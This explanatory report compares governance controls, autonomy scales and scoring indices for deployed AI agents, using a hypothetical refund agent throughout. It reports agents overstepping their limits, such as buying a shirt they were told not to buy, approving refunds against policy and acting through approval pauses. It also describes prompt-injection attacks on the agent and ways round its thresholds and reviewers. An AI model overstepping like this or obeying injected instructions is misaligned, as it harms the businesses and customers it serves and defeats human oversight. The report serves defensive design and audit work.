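# Comparing governance controls across deployed AI agents: frameworks, indices and what their scores mean

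## Agents, controls and the instruments that compare them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal by calling software tools, with limited human involvement. Companies run agents in customer service, programming and back-office work, and control them with access limits, approval steps, spending caps and logs. A growing number of published schemes list, check or score these controls. In the same year, one company can hold a certificate for its agent, be rated at stage 3 of a maturity model and rank eleventh in an index. Whether an outsider can conclude from these results that the company governs its agents better than a competitor depends on what the agents do, what the controls are, and how each scheme arrives at its result.

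### The refund agent

An online retailer might use a customer-service agent that can read orders and issue refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy, perhaps requests a photograph, and refunds the money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a similar agent in its code samples, with one tool that tracks an order and another that starts a refund. The guide divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. The retailer's agent has a large language model, tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and instructions that contain the refund policy. It also needs data, in this case order histories, addresses and payment details. Software runs the model in a loop, where it selects a tool, processes the result and selects the next tool, until it produces a final answer or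 reaches a turn limit.

The provider builds the model or the agent product, and the deployer uses it in its own operations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains these two legal terms as developers and users. The retailer is the deployer. If it bought the agent from a customer-service software company that rents the model from an AI laboratory, there are two providers, and the retailer controls neither. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this type of agent a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model.

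Retailers automated refunds long before language models. In the older software, a programmer wrote the steps (if the order is under 30 days old and cost less than $50, refund it), and a tester could check each branch. An agent chooses its own steps. OpenAI's guide recommends agents for refund approval because the decision involves judgement and exceptions, which a fixed checklist handles badly. But that flexibility also makes the agent hard to check, since the same complaint in different words may lead to a different decision. The agent can also treat a customer's message as an instruction. The guide's example of an attack is a message telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. The consultancy Bain adds that other companies' models, tools and connectors can change without notice, so an agent that uses them may change from one month to the next.

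Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, the agent also acts. Luitel (2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has one of the instruction, and the payment service has one of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task the shopper set.

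Something close to the refund example has already happened. DigitalToday, relaying a CNBC report, quotes an IBM security executive, Suja Viswesan, on a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT-services company Kyndryl, describes what appears to be the same case in more detail, saying that a customer talked the agent into a refund, without any hacking, and then left a glowing review. Kyndryl sells help with such problems, and DigitalToday gives neither the company's name nor the number of refunds, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 leaders, commissioned by the communications company Sinch, in which about 74% said they had shut down or rolled back an agent. That figure doesn't reveal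 much about frequency either, because a rollback can follow from bad refunds, a high bill or irritated customers. It does suggest that these companies were able to withdraw an agent when they wanted to.

### What counts as a control

A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or corrects a specified failure. For example, the failure might be a refund that the retailer's policy forbids. A preventive control stops it from happening, for instance by having the payment system reject any refund above $100 unless an employee has approved it. A detective control finds it afterwards, for instance by comparing refunds with the policy every night and alerting a manager to mismatches. A corrective control limits or repairs the damage, such as a switch that cuts the agent off from the refund tool, together with a procedure for recovering wrong payments. The switch must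 be tested before it is needed; Bain calls an untested stop-and-rollback "at best" a hope.

Auditors distinguish a control from its control objective, which states what the control must achieve but not how. AICPA (2019), the American accountants' body, defines the objective as the aim or purpose of specified controls. "No customer receives a refund that the policy forbids" is an objective that retailers can pursue in very different ways. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes this risk, and its main remedy is a better prompt, with a well-documented policy and clear examples. Bain wants hard limits that the platform enforces. Hard limits are stronger, because a cap in the payment system holds whatever text the model produces, while an instruction in the prompt only makes a wrong refund less likely. Yet a retailer with either one could tick "refund limit in place" on a form.

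The tick also does not distinguish between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness, as auditors of company accounts have long done. Design effectiveness is whether a control would work if run as described, and operating effectiveness is whether evidence shows that it did work over a period. The $100 cap has a design fault if the agent can split a $180 refund into two of $90. Even if that is fixed, the cap can fail in operation because the night shift approves every request within two seconds, or because somebody switched the cap off for a November sale and forgot to switch it back on.

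The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, ranks the types of test from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. A questionnaire of any length counts as asking, so it can't support that conclusion by itself. For the cap, performing the control again means submitting a test refund of $101 and seeing whether it is stopped.

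The standard applies imperfectly to agents. It treats an automated control as generally lower in risk than a manual one, provided the IT controls around it work. That suits the cap, which gives the same result every time. It is much less suited to a guardrail (an automatic check on an agent's inputs or outputs) that uses a second language model to judge whether a refund request looks honest. The PCAOB also accepts that a control can count as effective without working perfectly. Somebody therefore has to decide how many misses are tolerable for this type of guardrail, and two assessors may well decide differently.

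### Five instruments and what they produce

A control framework is an organised list of controls or control objectives, sometimes with instructions for assessing them. An index is a standard set of indicators that its publisher applies to many products or organisations, sometimes with a score. It is safer to sort instruments by what they produce than by their names, because the AI Safety Index awards grades and the AI Agent Index does not. The entries for the refund agent below are invented.

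| Instrument | What it produces | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control catalogue | A list | "Require human approval for refunds above a set limit" |
| Certification | Pass or fail | "Met the scheme's requirements at the audit in May" |
| Maturity model | A stage | "Retailer at stage 3 of 5: documented approval process for all agents" |
| Disclosure index | A record of what is public | "Emergency stop: documented. Outside testing: no information found" |
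| Graded index | A score or rank | "68 out of 100, ninth of 30" |

Only some of these results are about the retailer's own refund agent. The catalogue entry is a requirement, and it is the same whether or not the retailer knows about it. A maturity stage applies to the whole organisation, and the refund agent could be its worst-run agent. The disclosure index, if it covers products, describes what the software company sells, so every retailer that bought the product would share the same entry, whether it capped refunds at $20 or not at all. A blank in the record means only that nobody has published the information, so the control may still exist.

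There is also no way to convert results between rows, so two retailers cannot be ranked if one has a pass from one scheme and the other has a stage 3 from another.

### Five levels of autonomy

Agents need different controls partly because some operate with less user involvement than others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels, each named after the user's role at that level.

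At level 1 the user, here an employee, is an operator who runs the refund case and asks the agent for order details or a draft reply. At level 2 the employee is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. At level 3 the employee is a consultant. The agent runs the case and asks for advice, and the employee can comment or pause it but may have no direct way to take control. At level 4 the employee is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a signature, such as for a refund above $100. At level 5 the employee is an observer who can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

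Treating an employee as the user departs slightly from the scale, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for a refund agent is the customer. OpenAI advises developers to keep tool approvals on so that end users can confirm every operation. This is sensible for an agent that works in the user's own mailbox, but a customer asked to confirm her own refund will say yes. Knowing that an agent has an approval step therefore means little without knowing who approves.

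The level is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is; the retailer could run the same model at level 2 or level 4. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the tools. An agent that can only read tracking numbers might run at level 5 and do little harm. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises. That seems right as long as the tools stay the same. Even then, moving from level 4 to level 5 can add little risk. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent held back only by one easy click of approval has a similar risk to one that needs no click.

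The same product can also operate at different levels. Staufer and colleagues found business platforms where staff configure an agent at levels 1 to 2, and the finished agent then often runs at levels 3 to 5. Other scales use the same numbers and words differently. In the scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the AI is a collaborator at level 3, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the collaborator, at level 2.

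### Who wants a comparison

Buyers are one group that compares agents' controls. A retailer choosing between two refund agents wants to know which product allows a hard cap, staff approval and a complete log. It decides before running either agent, so its evidence is mostly about design.

An insurer has to decide whether to cover losses from an agent's mistakes, and at what price. It needs a score that rises as expected losses fall, and the agent's governance policies matter to it only so far as they reduce those losses. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for one such mistake, when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

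A board might be deciding whether the refund agent can move from level 4 to level 5. Bain argues that demonstrated performance should outweigh business pressure and launch dates in such decisions. For this decision, the most useful comparison may be with the same agent three months earlier, and its rank among competitors adds little.

Regulators usually need a minimum standard more than a ranking. California has set one that an inspector could check with a timer. From 1 January 2027, a business must try to connect a customer caught in a chatbot loop with a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

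The European Union's AI Act is broader and sets duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start of those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems within regulated products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates. Guides that still give 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems are out of date.

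The refund agent probably falls outside these duties, because refunds are not among the stand-alone fields that the National Law Review lists, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. If the same retailer used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent could well be covered. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendment left most of the Act's transparency duties in place, with a general start date of 2 August 2026. Those duties are more directly relevant to a system that interacts with customers.

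Suppose retailer A scores 72 on an index and retailer B scores 65. The scores alone don't show that A governs its agents better than B. A's agent may only answer questions about deliveries, while B's may pay out up to $500 without human supervision. The evidence may also differ, if A filled in a questionnaire and B let an auditor submit test refunds.

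## How security, application and observability controls work together

A customer writes that a $140 coffee machine leaks and asks for a refund. The retailer's agent may refund up to $500 but needs an employee's approval for anything above $100. Three groups of controls apply between the message and the payment. Security controls cover identity, credentials, permissions, isolation and defence against attack. Application controls limit what the agent may do in its task, including which tools it may call and how much it may pay out. Observability controls record and measure what the agent does and raise alarms.

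### Who is calling, and with what rights

The refund agent first looks up the order, so the order system must identify which program sent the request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refusing any agent that isn't on a central register. The check fails if several agents share a key or somebody steals one, because another agent or the thief can then send requests under the refund agent's name. The evidence for the check is the register and a log of sign-ins, and both can look normal after a theft.

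Short-lived credentials are less useful if stolen. The agent receives a token (a digital pass) that covers this order and expires when the case closes. The server that issues tokens records what each one allowed and for how long. The control fails when another part of the system keeps relying on an old permission. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, similar to the refund agent, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still uses permissions it stored earlier, the attacker can reach account functions that should need a new check each time, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

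An isolated runtime, which separates the agent's program from other agents and systems, should have blocked that last move. It fails when the separation has gaps, as it did in the example. The evidence for isolation is mostly configuration (which networks and files the agent can reach), plus a record of blocked connections. Isolation can also protect the evidence that other controls produce, as long as the agent can't write to the logs.

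Least privilege means giving the agent only the rights its task requires. The refund agent can read orders and pay refunds, but it can't change prices or open staff files. A list of granted rights and a log of refused requests show whether the retailer follows this rule. Least privilege is still open to what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. A customer who can't issue a refund may be able to get one just by persuading the agent.

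A gateway, such as the one Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells, sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call before it runs. Its rules run outside the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which makes them hard limits of the kind Bain recommends. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user named John may issue refunds, and the limit is "$500 or less". The gateway refuses every call that no rule permits.

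The example also shows how such a rule can go wrong. Its code requires an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the stated limit allows. That error is minor compared with a second gap: the rule checks each call separately, so it misses split refunds unless the retailer keeps a running total elsewhere. The gateway also has no effect on calls that reach the payment service by another route. It does leave good evidence in a log of each decision, which is written by a program other than the agent.

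### What the agent may do with a refund

The retailer lets the agent use three tools: order lookup, photo request and refund. A list like this fails when it is out of date or when a permitted tool can do more than its name suggests. It is also weak evidence of the agent's behavior. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did.

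The $500 refund ceiling in the AWS example belongs to both the application and security groups. It is an application control because it is a business decision about the agent's task, but a security control enforces it.

Since $140 is above $100, the agent's run pauses for an employee to review the proposed action. On some platforms the employee can edit the action as well as approve or reject it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But the agent may act despite the pause. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval pauses, cancellations and timeouts in six widely used agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, and found that none reliably held back actions.

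The employee who reviews an agent's work can fail too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the reviewers' first and last tenths of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would make more approvals reasonable. The *Singapore Consensus* also cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted agents more often, so some apparent neglect may be a different way of supervising.

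The quality of human review also depends on the reviewer's workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, where a tired reviewer is likely to approve a harmful action. A retailer that requires approval above $20 may therefore get less careful review than one that requires it above $100, even though its rule is stricter.

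An approval should leave a record of who approved what, and when. Zhao distinguishes a click in the agent's own interface from a grant, which is a permission that an independent server issues for an action with specified details. For the coffee machine refund, the grant would specify $140 and the customer's card. Without those details, an agent could obtain approval for one refund and pay another. Neither the click nor the grant shows whether the employee understood the case.

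Memory and data limits determine what an agent may store, for how long, and whose records it can use. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed model for governing AI in companies, describes a customer-support agent that may retrieve an outdated policy or rely on a note written by a different team. The agent could follow its instructions exactly and still give the wrong answer. A useful log would record which version of the policy and of each stored note was behind every decision. If the log contains only the final refund, nobody can tell whether an outdated policy or bad reasoning led to it.

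Guardrails check the text going into and out of an agent. Parwani (2026), a product head in AI security, argues in *From Guardrails to Governance* that they were designed to evaluate language and can't govern operations. For example, an agent can send a polite, accurate-sounding reply while refunding the wrong card. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) also count checks on tool calls as guardrails in *AI-GRACE*, so Parwani's division is a little too sharp. They do agree that detection can be imperfect, and advise backing important prohibitions with hard limits where possible. The log of blocked messages lists only what a guardrail caught, so somebody has to send test messages or examine the refunds to find out what it missed.

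### What the refund leaves behind

A trace is a connected record of the agent's steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the instruction behind each tool call, along with its permission, inputs, outputs, policy decision and approval status. An investigator could use this record to follow the coffee machine case from complaint to payment. A trace is inadequate if steps are missing or if it contains only the agent's description of what it did. Cuneo and colleagues want the record to distinguish what the agent attempted from what the system carried out, because a refund call can fail after the agent has told the customer that the money is on its way.

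Tamper-resistant logs make later changes detectable. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. But *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that a chain that has lost its newest entries still passes the check. A chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log that the agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none, and a log kept outside the software detected all 28. Retailers already have an outside record of refunds, because the payment company keeps its own list. Comparing that list with the agent's log exposes refunds that the agent didn't log and logged refunds that never happened.

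The retailer must also decide what happens when logging fails. If refunds continue, some will have no record. The gateway could instead hold each refund until it has safely stored the record, but then a full disk can halt every refund.

Anomaly alerts compare an agent's current behaviour with a rule or its normal pattern. If an agent that usually issues 40 refunds an hour issues 200, the system alerts a manager. Alerts can miss slow abuse that stays within the normal range, but very sensitive settings produce so many false alerts that staff stop reading them. Each alert records the time and the reason, and ideally what somebody did about it.

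The options for stopping an agent may be limited. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop functions in agent frameworks and finds that stopping work already under way mostly depends on the running program acting on the stop request. One protocol for communication between agents attempts to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". Killing the process is more forceful, but it doesn't recall a payment instruction already sent.

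Rollback has a similar limit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a return to an earlier saved state plus compensating actions for effects that have already occurred. Returning to the saved state can restore the agent's memory, but the compensating action for a refund might be an email asking for the money back. *Parallax* (2026) proposes reversible execution as a safeguard but states that it can't guarantee reversal outside the local environment. The best evidence for a stop control is a drill that records the times of the alert and the stop, and any refunds in between.

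### What the controls need from one another

An approval step offers little protection if the reviewer can't see a trace. An employee who sees only "Refund $140?" has no basis for refusing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work on users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 31 of those, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The refund reviewer needs to see the photograph, the relevant policy clause and the customer's earlier refunds, preferably from the source systems rather than the agent's summary.

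An alert helps only if someone has both the authority and the means to stop the agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. For agentic systems where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical. Language models classified the incidents, and the collection covers only cases that caused harm, so the 80% figure isn't a failure rate for stop buttons. It does suggest that an organization may have a written emergency procedure but no working way to stop the agent.

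Logs also depend on identity controls to show who acted. In a worked example by Zhao, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. People may have used the same account, so an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth. Similarly, if retail staff and the refund agent shared a login, even a complete payment record wouldn't show which of them issued a refund.

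The same method shows how much evidence an ordinary claim requires. Suppose the retailer claims that a person approves every refund above $100. One larger refund by the agent with no matching approval in a complete log disproves the claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the auditor needs a list, not written by the agent, of all such refunds and a matching approval for each. If the approval server lost an hour of records, it may be impossible to tell whether refunds in that hour were approved, and retailers seldom have a reason to report that on a questionnaire.

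A checklist that counts controls separately misses how they depend on each other. If it gives one point each for an approval step, a trace, an alert and a stop, a retailer with an alert and a stop scores two points. A retailer with an approval step and an alert also scores two, but its reviewer approves without seeing a trace and, with no stop, nobody can act on the alert.

### An instruction hidden in a message

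A customer's complaint might contain a passage telling the agent that staff have already approved the case and that it should pay immediately. The input guardrail should catch this, but an attacker can try different wording until one version gets through.

If the model follows the instruction, the identity checks don't help, because the request comes from the refund agent, with a valid token, from the right runtime. Least privilege still limits the damage, because a token for one order can't open other customers' records. The gateway applies the ceiling regardless of the message's content. It also holds any refund above $100, as long as it checks for a grant from the approval server rather than relying on the agent's statement that staff approved.

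The attacker must next get past the employee. If the agent writes the summary on the approval screen, the attacker may have influenced that too. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions work at Google DeepMind on attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. An employee who can open the original message and the photograph has a better chance of spotting the attack.

An attacker who knows about the threshold can ask for $95, so no employee sees the case and only observability controls are left to catch it. A rule might detect that many refunds just below $100 lack a photograph. Somebody then has to revoke the token or disable the refund tool, and check the agent's memory. If the agent stored the instruction as a note about refund policy, the losses can resume after a restart.

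The loss is roughly the size of each refund, times the refunds per hour, times the hours until the agent stops. Twelve $95 refunds an hour for four hours comes to $4,560. Lowering the approval threshold to $50 would roughly halve the loss if the attacker stayed below the new threshold at the same pace. Stopping the agent after two hours would have about the same effect. An application control can therefore partly substitute for an observability control here, but extra alerts would not make up for having no way to stop the agent.

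### Two schemes for dividing the controls

Published schemes divide these controls into layers in different ways. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) proposes MAAIS, a security framework with seven layers: infrastructure, data, model, agent execution and control, accountability and trustworthiness, user and access management, and monitoring and audit. The layers mostly correspond to the parts of the system or the functions that need protection, which suits a company whose network, data and access teams work separately.

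To check coverage, Arora and Hastings matched their layers to 12 attack tactics in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They matched eight of the tactics to two layers each. The exercise, which they call preliminary, shows that they intend at least one layer to address each tactic, but it doesn't test whether any control would stop an attack.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) mostly divides controls by when they act. The governance-objectives layer sets intentions, owners and thresholds. The design-time layer determines the architecture and the tools available to the agent. The runtime layer can allow, delay or block an action as it happens, and the assurance layer reviews the evidence afterwards.

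Koch's method turns a requirement into a record with seven parts, ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. For the approval rule, the actor *a* is the refund agent, the action *x* is issuing a refund, and the resource *r* is the retailer's money. The condition φ is that the refund exceeds $100 and has no grant. The decision δ is to escalate to an employee, the evidence ε is the grant and a log entry, and the owner *o* might be the head of customer service. The record is more useful than the statement "human oversight in place" because readers can immediately see if a part is missing.

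The next step is to ask whether software can enforce the rule at runtime. A rule suits runtime enforcement if the harm must be prevented in advance, the system can observe the relevant facts, the wording is exact, and applying the rule takes little judgement. Koch also considers how hard the action is to undo and how clear the evidence would be. In the worked case of a purchasing agent, a requirement for human approval above EUR 5,000 rates high. A requirement that supplier rankings be fair and contestable rates low, and Koch assigns it to design, audit and human review. By the same reasoning, software should enforce the $100 threshold but not "treat every complaint fairly". Koch presents the method as a design aid and hasn't tested it on deployed agents.

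### Three controls without a fixed place

Some controls fit more than one layer in either scheme, and more than one of the security, application and observability categories. Where Arora and Hastings list no matching control, the table gives the nearest layers.

| Control | MAAIS | Koch's method | Security, application, observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls | Monitoring and audit; partly accountability | Runtime for writing it, assurance for keeping and reviewing it | Observability, with security protecting the log |
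| Kill switch | No entry; nearest are agent execution, and monitoring and audit | Runtime for the switch, governance objectives for who may use it | Security if it revokes credentials, application if it disables a tool |
| Control on messages between agents | No entry; nearest are infrastructure, agent execution, and user and access | Design-time for permitted connections, runtime for checking each message | Security for the sender's identity, application for the content, observability for the record |

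The same tool-call log could serve as evidence for controls in three of Arora and Hastings' categories. They list "immutable logging" under monitoring and audit, provenance mechanisms under accountability, and access monitoring under user and access management. Koch explicitly separates recording from replay, because recording happens while the agent runs and replay happens later.

The kill switch is harder to classify because it combines a mechanism, a trigger and a person with authority. The Australian Signals Directorate organises its guidance by stages from design to operation and covers these parts under several headings: human interruption under oversight, automatic restriction of permissions under third-party components, and pauses triggered by alerts under monitoring. Sure covers how to stop an agent in a single domain, agentic execution control. The Directorate's guidance also splits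 up the controls on messages between agents, with authentication under identity management and audit logs under accountability.

Among other instruments, the AI Enterprise Control Index has eight layers and five shields, the CASE maturity index has four layers, and the AI Controls Matrix is divided into domains. Layers with similar names in different instruments do not necessarily match.

This affects any per-layer score. Suppose a retailer has a tamper-resistant log and anomaly alerts, which an assessor counts under monitoring, and a sandbox, a tool list and a refund ceiling, which count under execution. It has no kill switch. Each layer's score is the share of its controls in place, and the overall score is the average of the two.

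| Where the missing kill switch counts | Monitoring | Execution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Execution only | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| Both layers | 67% | 75% | 71% |

The retailer's controls are identical in all three rows, but its overall score varies by 17 points. A consultant would tell it to improve monitoring under the first assignment and execution under the second. Two retailers' layer scores are therefore comparable only if the assessors used the same list of controls, assigned each control to the same layer and treated overlaps the same way. Even then, a buyer who wants to know whether anyone can stop the agent has to check the kill switch entry, because a monitoring score of 67% could mean that either the kill switch or the alerts are missing.

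## The AI Enterprise Control Index: layers, owners and required evidence

The AI Enterprise Control Index assigns each control to one layer, with one owner and a required piece of evidence. This is meant to prevent scoring differences caused by double counting. For example, counting a missing kill switch in two layers instead of one can lower a retailer's score from 88% to 71%. *The Implementation Gap* (Janssen, 2026) describes the index and compares it with others. Jeroen Janssen developed the index through Apparens, the consultancy he founded, and also advises the Dutch Tax Authority on AI governance.

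Janssen reviewed 35 documents, including laws, standards, risk catalogues and research on agents, and found that none specified who is responsible for controls. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,700 risks but proposes no controls or owners. Research on blocking bad actions as they happen describes the software in detail but leaves open who writes its rules and who audits it. A retailer has the same problem if its policy requires human oversight of refunds but no particular person has to produce last month's approvals when an auditor asks for them.

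### Layers that follow the organisation chart

The index has eight layers, numbered from 0 to 7. The questions about the refund agent are invented.

| Layer in Janssen's index | What it covers | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Strategy and Accountability | Risk appetite, AI charter, the board's responsibility | How much may wrong refunds cost in a month? |
| L1 Ethics, Fairness and Accountability | Fairness methods, fundamental rights | Does the agent refuse some groups of customers more often? |
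| L2 Applications and Agents | AI applications and agents in use | Which actions may the agent take? |
| L3 AI Engineering | Model lifecycle, evaluation, prompts | Who tests a new version of the prompt? |
| L4 Data and Context | Data quality, origin and classification | Does the agent read the current refund policy? |
| L5 Systems and Sources | Connections between systems, vendor management | How does the agent reach the payment service? |
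| L6 People, Skills and Operating Model | Skills, organisational design | Do the employees who approve refunds have enough time? |
| L7 Infrastructure | Computing, networks, identity, secrets | Where does the retailer store the agent's keys? |

Arora and Hastings divided controls mostly by the part of the system they apply to, and Koch mostly by when the controls act. Janssen divides them by who is responsible. He argues that a chief technology officer owns infrastructure, engineering pipelines and the connections between systems, rather than a "risk domain". A chief data officer owns data at every stage of a system's life. If a layer matches something an executive already runs, that executive is clearly responsible for any control missing from it.

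The layers match company roles only loosely. By Janssen's description, the chief technology officer would own most of three layers (AI Engineering, Systems and Sources, and Infrastructure). Companies also divide this work differently, and an online shop with 60 employees may not have a chief data officer. Janssen says the index assumes a company with a board or executive committee and separate functions for risk, data governance, security and technology. A large retailer fits that description much better than a small one.

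Janssen assigns work that concerns every layer to five functions he calls shields. The compliance shield keeps the inventory of AI systems and a central store of evidence, the "Evidence Factory". The security shield covers adversarial testing and incident response, and the supply-chain shield covers dependence on vendors and ways to leave them. The observability shield handles monitoring, alerts and audit logs. The fifth shield tracks cost, including whether a system earns back what it costs to run. For the refund agent, it might show that the retailer spends $4 on model calls to decide a $3 refund.

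### One control, one owner

The aim is for every control to appear exactly once. If a control could belong to two layers or shields, a boundary rule assigns it to one, gives the reason and specifies how the two work together. Janssen's example is the definition of risk appetite, which could plausibly belong to either the strategy layer or the compliance shield.

Two assessors who followed the index's boundary rules would count the kill switch once and in the same place, so they could no longer score identical controls at 88% and 71%. These rules are probably the index's most useful feature for comparing companies.

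However, the rules have to cover many overlaps. Vendor management belongs to the Systems and Sources layer, while supplier assurance belongs to the supply-chain shield. Identity and secrets come under Infrastructure, although security has its own shield, and two of the eight layers have "Accountability" in their names. A company that doesn't apply the rules carefully could easily count some controls twice.

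A single owner also doesn't guarantee that the control works when needed. Suppose the head of security owns the kill switch, but only a customer-service supervisor sees the alert at 3 a.m. The head of security can answer for the switch at an audit, but the supervisor needs permission to use it.

### Eight documents and a gate

The index requires eight documents. A system card describes each AI system's purpose and risk class, and a datasheet records where its data came from. An evaluation plan sets the tests to run before launch, and a schedule of later evaluations sets the tests and thresholds to use afterwards. The Agent Control Declaration states what an agent may do. A risk acceptance record is signed by whoever accepted a remaining risk. A supplier assurance pack sets requirements for vendors, and an incident report covers an incident's causes and effects.

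Each control has a card that links it to its evidence. Apparens gives the example of data lineage, the record of where data came from and where it went, in *The AI Accountability Trap*, Janssen's workbook for the index. The card requires a traceable record from the source to the model's output and names the chief data officer as owner. A system can't be deployed if this record is missing at a governance gate, a checkpoint it must pass before it proceeds. For the refund agent, the record would have to show which version of the refund policy the agent read.

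The workbook begins with executives who showed Janssen well-designed frameworks, sometimes with a certificate attached. When he asked for evidence that the data lineage control had operated the previous month, "the room would go quiet". He was asking about operating effectiveness, which a list of controls can't show. The workbook also describes companies that finish a model's documentation the week before an external review, or backdate a risk assessment. To address this, it bars companies from using out-of-date documents to pass a gate.

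A gate still checks the system at only one moment. A month later, the night shift may start approving every refund within two seconds, and only the later evaluations could reveal it. Most of the eight documents also come from inside the company, and by the PCAOB's ranking, inspecting them provides weaker evidence than submitting a test refund of $101.

### The refund agent's declaration

The Agent Control Declaration has six fields. Janssen expects a product owner to fill it in, a security officer to review it and the risk function to approve it, all before the agent goes live. The retailer's declaration might look like this, with invented entries.

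| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Intermediate: pays refunds up to $100 alone; an employee approves larger ones |
| Tool permissions | Order lookup (read only); photo request; refund (up to $500 per order). No other tools |
| Memory policy | Deletes case notes when the case closes; keeps policy notes, which only staff can write; stores no payment details |
| Data scope | Orders and deliveries of the customer in the current case; no staff files; nothing classified above "customer confidential" |
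| Evaluation method | Staff recheck 5% of small refunds every week; 200 test complaints run every night and after each model change |
| Incident triggers | Any call to an unlisted tool; more than 80 refunds in an hour; more than five refunds of $90 to $100 in an hour without a photograph |

An assessor can check each entry against the running system, but not a statement such as "appropriate safeguards in place". The last trigger would also catch the attacker who asks for $95 at a time. At twelve refunds an hour, the sixth would set it off within half an hour. If staff then stopped the agent immediately, the loss would be $570 instead of $4,560.

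But the declaration only works if someone turns it into software settings. The declared limit and the one in the code can differ, as they did in the AWS example. The six fields also don't cover how staff stop the agent, how long a stop takes or who approves the larger refunds. Janssen suggests a confidence threshold as one possible trigger. It would be a weak trigger for this agent, because a customer who has talked the agent into a refund may have made it very confident.

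The autonomy scale is Janssen's own. At level 1 a human approves every action, and at level 5 the agent is fully autonomous within its declared scope. The paper doesn't define the levels between, so two retailers with identical refund agents could reasonably declare level 3 and level 4. Level 5 is close to the observer level on Feng and colleagues' scale, but the two scales don't match at level 1. An agent that plans the whole case and asks an employee to click before each action is at level 1 on Janssen's scale but level 4 on Feng and colleagues', where an employee who only clicks is an approver.

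The labels can confuse readers too, since the index uses L1 to L5 for both layers and autonomy levels. In the workbook, a semi-autonomous agent is "L2", which is also the label for the Applications and Agents layer.

### Controls present, and what fails without them

The index has a Control Index view, which shows the controls in place in each layer and shield, and a Forensic Exposure view, which shows what fails when a control is absent. For example, the first view might show that an approval step exists, who owns it and where the approvals are stored. The second might show that, without this step, a hidden instruction in a complaint can produce a $500 refund that no employee sees.

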